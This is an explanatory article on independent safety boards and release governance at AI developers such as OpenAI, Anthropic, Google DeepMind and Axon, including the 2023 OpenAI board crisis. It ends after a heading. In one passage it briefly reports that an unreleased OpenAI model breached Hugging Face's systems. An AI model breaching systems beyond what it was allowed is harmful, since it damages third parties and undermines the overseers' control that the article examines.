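# Independent safety boards at AI developers: keeping release decisions apart from funding

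## How a release is decided and where money bears on it

An independent safety board at an AI developer is a body of overseers outside management with a formal say in whether a model is safe enough to release. Few such bodies carry that name. Some are advisory panels, while others are nonprofit parents, trusts or board committees. Their powers range from giving an opinion to stopping a launch. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee of its board that can hold back a release. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees elect a majority of the company's directors.

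Independent safety boards exist because the executives who raise an AI developer's money usually also make the release decision. This is the decision to make a model available to the company's own staff, to selected customers or to the public. Developers of the largest models need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and an executive who has promised investors growth has a reason to read a borderline test result as a pass. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), count the release decision among the most important points for intervening to reduce risk, because the company can still find a flaw and stop the release.

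### From finished training to release

Large developers set out their procedure in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what must be in place before they proceed. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is unusually explicit about who does what, so OpenAI's process is a convenient example.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Researchers first keep the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. Staff then use it under close monitoring, and outside customers get access last. Internal deployment is already a release, and outsiders are less likely to notice it than external deployment.

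Testing begins with automated evaluations that stand in for dangerous abilities, such as solving the laboratory problems that a person making a biological weapon would face. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, at its most capable settings, to find out what a determined abuser could get from it. They set in advance the score at which a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI has two thresholds: "High" for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" for abilities that open an unprecedented route. The results go into a Capabilities Report. If doubt remains, slower tests can follow, including laboratory studies and attempts by human experts to break the model.

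Employees do most of this testing, and in 2026 their place in the company was disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. On either account, the testers report through the company's ordinary chain of command. Some outsiders now work alongside them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

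The Capabilities Report goes to an internal Safety Advisory Group. Its members can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. If it has crossed one, they also read a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk. They can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. Under the framework, they should keep their recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks, which seems to have been written with the launch timetable in mind.

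The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. The group only advises. Company leadership can decide without it, and in OpenAI's wording the group has no ability to "filibuster". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, appears to set a firmer limit. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds what OpenAI itself judges acceptable unless further measures bring the risk down, and it documents why it considers the risk acceptable.

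After the executives decide on a release, the Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board may reverse it. The release therefore goes ahead if the directors do nothing.

Anthropic follows a similar order through a different process. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models then in use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the report and any deployment plans that follow from it. They promptly share that decision with the board and the trust. This is weaker than a notice right, which requires that a named body be told of an act beforehand, even though it cannot stop it. As an exception, the policy requires both bodies' approval when a comparison with the risks of other developers'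 models plays a major role in the case for going ahead.

Astra, an OpenAI model of 2026, shows how the procedure works at the highest risk level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, rates it as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, after concluding that Astra might reach that level and after another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had announced in 2025 that it expected to update the framework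 before it had a Critical model, so the rewrite alone is not evidence of bad faith. Still, the leadership decides on changes to the framework as it does on releases, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

Sometimes a government adds a step to the release process. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with access approved customer by customer.

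### Where money comes in

Money bears on a release decision most obviously through revenue. For example, a developer with sales of $50 billion a year takes in about $1 billion a week. If holding back a model cuts sales by a tenth during the delay, because some customers wait and others go elsewhere, each week costs about $100 million and an eight-week delay costs about $800 million. The tenth is an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. The developer will recover the sales to customers who waited, but may permanently lose customers who signed with a rival.

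Overseers are cheap compared with that sum. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was offering a base salary of $550,000, plus equity, for a head of preparedness, whose duties included setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed restrictions. The cost of one week's delay in the illustration would cover about 180 such salaries for a year. A company can therefore easily fund a large safety staff and still find it very expensive to follow its recommendations. Safeguards also have running costs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing for safety monitoring during development at 20 percent and predicted that paused training would lengthen release cycles.

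The equity in that job offer is another way money can affect a release decision. Staff who hold shares, including those who judge the risks, gain when a successful launch raises the company's value. They are not financially disinterested, which would mean having no shares or pay that rise and fall with the company's value. This proves nothing about any particular test result, and shares also give staff a reason to fear a disaster that would ruin the company. But the gain from a launch comes soon and is fairly likely, while the disaster is remote and much of the harm would fall on other people.

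Investors can affect releases without commenting on a model. Schuett and colleagues describe "mission drift", in which new investors who care more about profit gradually shift a company's focus away from safety. Investors can also ask for a different corporate structure. Caputo (2024) noted in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that OpenAI was seeking $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion while it planned to replace the structure that had let its board dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in 2023. A more ordinary corporate form would let it raise more money. Terms of this kind change who makes the next release decision long before there is a model to discuss.

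Computing suppliers have a similar influence over developers. A developer that has reserved computing capacity years ahead must pay for it whether or not its new model is on sale. The supplier earns more when customers use the models heavily, and it may also be an investor, as Microsoft is in OpenAI.

Rivals' launches put outside pressure on release decisions. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, which Schuett and colleagues cite as a case of commercial pressure. Safety frameworks now openly allow for competition. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.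 Fortune (2025) described the policy more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model of critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when, as Semafor reported, it dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capability far outstripped safety research. One executive's reason was that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

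Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is serious and not only commercial, but a company worried only about market share would make the same one. An outsider cannot easily tell which motive is behind it, which is a good reason to want someone without a stake in the launch to examine the claim.

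### The legal parts

Every arrangement for separating release decisions from funding uses a few standard parts of company law. This section describes American law because OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies.

Stockholders elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Directors owe a duty of care, to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, to put the interests of the company and its stockholders ahead of their own. Schuett and colleagues point out that many directors work part-time and depend on management for information. A board with full legal power over a release may therefore know only what the executives chose to tell it.

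Shareholders' voting power need not be proportional to the money they invest. A company can issue several classes of shares, and one class may carry ten votes a share, another none, and another the sole right to elect certain directors. Investors can therefore own most of a company's value but elect only a minority of its board.

A board committee is a group of directors that the full board has given a task or a power. The board can usually change the committee's membership or dissolve it, unless the company's charter or an outside agreement prevents that.

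Nonprofits have no stockholders. Many have a self-perpetuating board, whose members choose their successors. A nonprofit can control a business by holding the shares that elect the business's directors. The business's investors then cannot vote out the nonprofit's directors.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The law does not rank the two, so directors may accept a costly delay for the sake of safety, but the corporate form alone will rarely require them to. OpenAI has a stricter rule for safety and security decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), its directors may consider only the company's mission in these decisions, not stockholders' financial interests.

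In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can sue if the trustees neglect their duty. A purpose trust serves an aim and has no such beneficiaries, so its founders have to give somebody else the power to hold the trustees to that aim.

### Six questions for every arrangement

A body's name is a poor guide to its strength. Schuett and colleagues ask what responsibilities an ethics board has, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, whether its decisions are binding and what resources it needs. Caputo uses independent US government agencies as a model. The Federal Reserve, for example, is funded by interest on securities it owns, and its governors serve staggered 14-year terms and are protected from dismissal without cause. Most of the questions in the table below come from these two accounts, with enforcement added. The last column gives the answers for OpenAI's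 Safety Advisory Group under the 2025 framework.

| Question | Why the answer matters | Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseers? | People who owe their seats to the chief executive may hesitate to obstruct a launch. | The chief executive or a delegate appoints the members and the chair; members serve one-year terms. |
| Who pays them? | Ring-fenced funding, which executives cannot cut, delay or attach conditions to, takes away one means of pressure. | Company leadership controls the resources. |
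| What needs their consent? | Under a consent right, an act may not go ahead unless a named body agrees. | Nothing. |
| What are they told? | Overseers cannot object to a result they never see. | They receive the capability and safeguard reports. |
| Who can overrule them? | An override lets others reverse a decision, remove an overseer or end the arrangement. | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the result. |
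| Who can enforce the rules? | If nobody can enforce a promise, the company can drop it at will. | Employees can report violations through an internal channel. |

Caputo, writing about an earlier version of the framework, considered this arrangement circular because the board relies on groups that the chief executive controls for the information it needs to counterbalance the chief executive. He proposed board ratification of appointments, protection against removal, and a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. He acknowledged that these measures would cause friction and take resources away from delivering AI's benefits. In the version he examined, the leadership consulted the board on appointments, but the 2025 text mentions only the leadership.

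An overseer can be independent of a company's executives, its investors, or its financial performance, and one kind of independence does not guarantee the others. A director nominated by a large investor can defy the chief executive and still want an early launch. A safety officer whom only the board can dismiss may hold shares worth more than a lifetime's salary. Trustees with no shares may depend on executives for every document they read. A nonprofit parent's directors may own nothing in the business even though the nonprofit's own wealth depends on how the business performs.

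Outside testers are harder to keep independent, since a firm can own no shares in a developer and still depend on its contracts for income. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers of its Risk Reports forbid the reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the work and their superiors from having any financial interest in Anthropic. The rules also advise against using teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the trust must approve its choice.

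## Advisory boards without legal power: Google, DeepMind and Axon

The simplest way for a company to bring in overseers is to ask a group of outside experts for advice. The company creates the board, usually pays for it, chooses at least its first members and can close it. The company doesn't need the power to override the board because it can ignore the advice. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, set up such a board in 2016. The police equipment maker Axon did so in 2018, and Google itself in 2019. All three boards no longer exist. DeepMind also negotiated with Google for years over a stronger, legal separation but did not get one.

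### What makes a board's decisions binding

Schuett and colleagues compare six jobs an ethics board could do at an AI company: advise the directors, oversee model releases and publications, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethics principles, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. A board that oversees releases might write a general strategy, such as releasing a small model first and larger ones only if nobody seriously misuses it. It might also examine a particular model and, with enough power, veto or delay its launch. The researchers warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board.

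How much power a board can have depends largely on its legal form. An internal board is made up of employees, who can get information easily, but management can overrule or disband the board and punish its members. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract to serve the company. It is more independent, but it knows only what is public and what the company shares. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to want one.

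Only a board set up outside the company can readily make its decisions binding. The company agrees by contract to follow the board's decisions, perhaps with a penalty if it does not. The contract can also allow an override, for instance if the company's directors vote to reverse a decision by the same majority as the board reached. Even so, the board cannot force the company to obey, and the worst legal consequence of a breach is liability under the contract. A penalty far below the cost of a delay will not stop a launch. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts.

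They also show how membership and voting rules can weaken a board. The first appointments matter most, and they suggest that a special committee should often make them. The board should choose later members itself, because otherwise the company can gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, which should never be the member's view on a substantive question. If the required majority or quorum is too high, the board may be unable to decide anything. If the board can meet only when the company asks, it cannot respond to an emergency.

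The boards at Google, DeepMind and Axon had no binding contracts. They could influence the companies only by publishing their views, through members resigning, or with support from employees and shareholders. Employees might threaten to leave, and shareholders might press the company.

### Google's council of 2019

Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council at a conference on 26 March 2019. He said it would review the company's projects and plans, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). The eight members included the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google planned to hold four meetings that year,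 starting in April, and to publish a summary of the discussions, according to the company's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). Google wanted the council's perspectives "to inform our work" on matters such as facial recognition, but gave it no power to stop a product.

Thousands of employees signed an open letter demanding the removal of James, whose views they called anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*). The drone executive's presence revived worries about military uses of AI (Inquirer Technology, *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board*, 2019). Acquisti resigned within a week, saying the council was not the "right forum" (Mobile World Live). On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google ended the council and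 promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

The council changed no product. Employees pressured Google over the council's membership, and Google could relieve that pressure by closing the council. Schuett and colleagues attribute part of the failure to careless appointments, which seems right. A council that had done useful work might have had defenders, but this one was at most a few days from its first meeting.

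### The DeepMind Health panel

DeepMind Health, the company's hospital software unit, created its Independent Review Panel when it launched in February 2016. The unit's main product was Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses to patients who might have a sudden kidney injury. The app used patient records from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, and many people worried about a Google company handling such records.

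The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) explained in its first annual report that its nine members signed no secrecy agreements, could speak to the press whenever they wished and set their own agenda. They had a secretariat and a budget of £50,000 a year from DeepMind Health, and could hire any expert without DeepMind Health's approval. They were unpaid, and their only obligation was to publish an annual report. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, exceeding its budget, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*.

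In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, the panel's chair, the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, describes how it used this freedom. The panel hired a security firm to inspect everything from the app's code to the physical security of the data centre, then published the whole report, including a few minor failings. It also commissioned a legal opinion on whether DeepMind had taken more control over the Royal Free's data than the law allowed. The opinion cleared DeepMind, and the UK's Information Commissioner later agreed, although she found that the hospital trust had broken data protection law. Huppert says the panel would have published the opinion whatever it concluded. Because it favoured DeepMind, it is not known how the company would have reacted to an unfavourable one.

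The panel did change the unit's behaviour. In 2017 it criticised DeepMind Health for doing too little to engage the public. A year later the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) called public engagement the area of "most radical transformation", after the unit had set up a patient group and held a series of public events. Huppert credits the panel with several such improvements, but not with stopping or delaying a product.

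By 2018 the members thought unpaid work was unsustainable, and new terms gave each of them £6,157 a year. The same terms made modest concessions to the company. DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say on new members, which let the company veto new reviewers, and the panel would give five working days' notice before publishing anything outside its annual report.

A more serious weakness was that Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, owned DeepMind Health. In June 2018 the panel asked how far the unit could resist if Alphabet told it to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could undo. It recommended that the unit find ways to entrench its separation. On 13 November DeepMind announced that the unit would move to Google, and Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. Huppert attributes the closure to a reorganisation, not to anything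 the panel had published, and adds that neither team that took over the work adopted an equivalent.

### DeepMind's talks with Google

Meanwhile, DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google over an independent legal structure for the whole company, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. One idea was to use a legal structure that nonprofits use, because the founders thought that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google called off the talks, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff in April 2021 that the effort was over. According to the newspaper, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

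DeepMind's founders probably had their best chance of a binding separation before the 2014 sale, when they could still refuse Google's offer. After the sale, they were asking Google to give up control it had already bought, and Google could let the talks run on for years without losing anything.

Internal bodies have taken part in some of DeepMind's release decisions. According to Schuett and colleagues, an Institutional Review Committee oversaw the company's human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that has reached a listed level of dangerous capability goes on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds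 the case for its safety adequate. The framework names three councils that may review the response when a model comes close to such a level: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

Formally, this is a consent right, which neither Google's external council nor the DeepMind Health panel ever had. Google DeepMind's reviewers therefore have more formal power over a release than the outside experts did, but they are much less independent because their councils are part of the company whose product they are judging.

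### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which sells Taser electric weapons and body cameras to the police, does not develop frontier models, but its AI Ethics Board offers the fullest test of how advice fares against a company's commercial plans. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board's purpose was to guide and advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products". It then had eleven members, with backgrounds in computing, law, civil liberties and policing. Axon picked the first members, who suggested later ones. Each member could receive $5,000 a year and $5,000 for each of two full meetings, plus travel costs.

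Members of Axon's board signed limited secrecy agreements that barred them from discussing products in development until Axon made them public. Axon also promised to involve the board as early as possible in the development of new products. Several civil rights advocates declined to join, some because of the secrecy terms.

The board's 2019 report concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and that it should at least become far more accurate and work equally well across races and genders first. Axon dropped the idea in response, though growing public opposition to police face recognition may also have influenced the decision. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the resigning members also took some credit for the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media.

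The decision on face recognition lasted six years. In December 2025, police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing it on Axon cameras, with about 50 officers and watch lists of some 7,000 people, Sentinel Colorado reported. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the trial early-stage field research and said the technology had become much more accurate. Axon also acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people, which bears on the board's condition of equal performance. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board but was by then an outsider, wanted Axon to publish its evaluations.

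The board broke up over a different product. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how Axon told the board in 2021 that it planned a Taser to mount on drones and robots. The members spent more than a year on the proposal. They narrowed it to a pilot in which police would use the drone when it was dangerous for an officer to go near an armed person, since officers in that position often use their guns. They then designed safeguards, including a lock only a supervisor could release and a public record of every use.

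Despite these safeguards, the board voted eight to four against the pilot, just short of the 67 percent majority that Schuett and colleagues give as one example of a voting threshold. Members had considered the argument, also made by AI developers, that a careful company can set high standards for its industry by moving first. They weighed this against the danger that rivals would follow with fewer safeguards and that Axon would then lower its own.

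Less than three weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. A gunman had just killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never evaluated this use, which would also involve surveillance cameras in schools. Axon told the members shortly before the announcement, and they pleaded with it to pull back. A right to advance notice would have given them no more than this chance to object. Axon had promised to consult the members, and they believed it broke that promise.

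On 6 June nine of the twelve members resigned. Smith said the same day that Axon was pausing the project, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The board disbanded soon afterwards. Friedman and colleagues write that within months Smith was again trying to win acceptance for armed drones. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Axon later bought a military drone maker. Axon replaced the board with the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

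### Speed, expertise and resignation

The case for advisory boards is reasonable. A company can set one up without rewriting its charter or persuading investors to give up votes. The board provides expertise that the company's staff may lack, and critics whose careers do not depend on the company. If the company ignores these advisers, they can resign publicly and damage its reputation, which it hired them partly to improve.

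A company can set up an advisory board quickly, but it can also dissolve one quickly, as Google did with its council after nine days. The advice itself can also be slow. Axon's board held two full meetings a year and took more than a year on one proposal. That was acceptable for a drone still far from sale, but a developer that wants to release a model within weeks would need advisers who can meet at short notice and understand the test results when they arrive.

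There is better evidence that the advisers' expertise is useful. The DeepMind Health panel's security review and the Axon board's work on face recognition were both competent, and both companies acted on them. However, what advisers can learn depends partly on what they agree to keep secret. Huppert found that without confidentiality terms, the panel could not hear about some plans at Alphabet. Axon's board members heard about products years ahead, but could not warn the public about the drone until Axon announced it. Advisers to an AI developer would face a harder choice between learning more and being free to speak publicly, because test results may contain details that help an attacker.

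Resignations brought about a pause only at Axon, where they did so within days, after a formal vote had failed to do so. The public outcry probably also contributed. But Axon gave up few immediate sales by pausing, since Friedman told reporters that the drone was a couple of years away even on the company's own best timeline. A developer with a finished model and waiting customers would lose revenue from the first day of a pause, and might accept a week of bad publicity instead.

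Members can also resign only once. Axon's critics lost their access to its plans when they left, and the company could choose more cautious successors. Acquisti's resignation added to the pressure on Google's council but did not change the company's products. The DeepMind Health reviewers never had a comparable decision to resign over, because their panel ended with the unit it reviewed. Threatening to resign might in principle do more good, since advisers keep their seats if the company gives way. But the threat works only if the company believes the departures would hurt it, and Axon went ahead with its announcement after its advisers had begged it not to.

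## A nonprofit board that can dismiss the chief executive: OpenAI to 2023

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the company's chief executive, while the advisers at Google, DeepMind and Axon could resign but had no power over anyone else's job. The directors sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI and did not need investors' approval. They dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

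### The structure in November 2023

Elon Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It was funded by donations, which its directors soon concluded would not cover their plans. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), describes how the board moved the business and all the employees into a new for-profit subsidiary in 2019 so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The board also adopted a new mission statement, which left out the phrase about financial return.

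According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit wholly owned a managing company, which controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, the employees and most of the investors. By Fried and Reiter's figures, the holding company owned 51 percent of the operating company and Microsoft owned the other 49 percent. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion but had no seat on the board and, as Confino (2023) reported during the crisis, could not tell OpenAI what to do.

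OpenAI also capped profits. Investors and employees could receive up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. For the earliest investors the multiple was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. A cap that high did little to weaken anyone's interest in profit and mainly gave the nonprofit a claim on very large gains.

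Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The board was self-perpetuating, and a majority could add or remove members, according to the press article *Non-profit motives*. The independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the dismissal. But they held only three of the six seats, so they needed the support of at least one insider to act.

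The directors owed their duty to the mission. Unlike directors of a public benefit corporation, they could put investors last. The company told investors that they might lose everything and would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Fried and Reiter found no legal duty that would have stopped the directors from harming investors.

McCauley later testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the court dismissed in May 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

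### From the vote to the reinstatement

The attempt to remove Altman began with two of his executives. Sutskever testified that he had been considering it for at least a year and that he compiled evidence at the board's request (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). His document was 52 pages long. By some accounts, much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer (Field, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, 2026).

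On Thursday 16 November Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive.

Altman learned of his dismissal in a video call at noon on Friday. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Microsoft learned of the decision moments before the public did. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three senior researchers were also leaving, including Aleksander Madry, who led a team that evaluated potential risks from AI.

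Over the weekend Microsoft publicly promised to work with Murati while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, led other investors in pressing for the same outcome, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board alongside Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. According to Reuters, the directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership.

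On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. It told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee.

On Monday most of the staff signed a letter threatening to accept that offer unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Fried and Reiter report 700 signatures from 770 employees, and Field reports more than 750 within days. On either count, over nine in ten signed. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Even without him, the three independent directors were a majority of the four remaining board members, and nobody else had the legal power to remove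 them.

The directors gave in on Wednesday 22 November and reinstated Altman as chief executive, though he did not rejoin the board until March 2024. D'Angelo kept his seat, the other directors stepped down, and two new ones joined. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### What the record settles

The signed documents, text messages and public statements leave little doubt about the order of events, but the reasons are harder to establish. Early press accounts described a fight between safety and commerce, and Fried and Reiter still think that worry about Altman commercialising products too quickly was apparently part of the motive. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated after the board changed, found that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not concern about AI safety. OpenAI published only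 a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

The former directors' testimony mostly agrees with that finding. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley listed much the same concerns and added that senior leaders had also complained to the board. A letter from the campaign group Public Citizen quotes one of the directors as saying the decision was about the board's ability to "effectively supervise the company".

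However, trust is harder to separate from safety than the review's conclusion suggests, because a board that cannot believe its chief executive cannot know whether a model has passed its tests. McCauley connected the two when she testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. The directors felt misled about safety processes and product releases, among other matters, so they could have acted over honesty and still have had safety in mind.

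Altman rejected the witnesses' portrayal of him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes Murati as saying that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". But she also called her concerns "completely management related", which does not suggest that she wanted him removed over safety.

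All these witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, Sutskever had left to start a rival company, and Altman was defending his job. Sutskever's document is better evidence in one respect, because he wrote it before the dismissal, when nobody knew how the affair would end. But if much of it came from Murati, the two are not independent sources.

The text messages also do not make clear how firm the board was. Overnight from Sunday to Monday, Murati told Altman that the directors were convinced he had to go. He asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", and she replied only that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night. The directors may have changed their minds, or Altman may have mistaken a negotiation for an offer.

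The parties also disagreed about whether the board had acted properly. Kwon accused the directors of breaching their duties. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of its most important tasks. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, but his view on this point is conventional.

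### Why legal control was not enough

The directors controlled the company, but they could not make its employees stay. Most workers who threaten to resign risk losing their income, colleagues and projects. Microsoft's offer removed nearly all of that risk, since the whole staff could move together and keep working under the same leaders. Advisers' resignations had led Axon to pause a product, but at OpenAI the employees' threat to resign worked against the overseers, because the company could replace directors far more easily than several hundred AI researchers and engineers.

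The threat to leave was never tested, so no one knows how many of the people who signed the letter would have gone. Some may have signed because everyone around them did. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, which is a different motive from believing that the dismissal was wrong. But the directors had to decide before they could find out how many would leave.

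Microsoft had also supplied OpenAI's cloud computing since its first investment, and OpenAI could neither train new models nor serve its customers without it. OpenAI might have survived a dispute with one of several suppliers, but its directors were in dispute with the only one it had. Microsoft also held 49 percent of the equity and had just offered OpenAI's staff new jobs, so it could press its case without a board seat.

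Employees also had money at stake, because Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares. The for-profit business was reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. At $80 billion, a 0.01% stake is worth $8 million. Few buyers would have paid that price for a company that had lost Altman and most of its researchers.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter cited by Fried and Reiter, calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders" and argues that they will care more about profit than about the mission. The timing of the letter fits this argument, but the argument is hard to prove from the letter itself. The signatories wrote that the board had "undermined our mission and company", and they could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board. Their stated view matched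 their financial interest. The independent directors, who had no shares, were asking employees with a great deal to lose to accept a decision that the directors would not explain.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff also weakened the directors' best argument for holding out. If OpenAI collapsed and its work stopped, a director could claim that this served a mission of safe AI. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would do much the same work inside an ordinary listed company with no nonprofit above it. The board would still have full control of OpenAI but would lose its influence over the technology it was supposed to oversee. By Monday, this gave even directors who cared nothing for investors a reason to compromise.

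### Tallarita's argument about amoral drift

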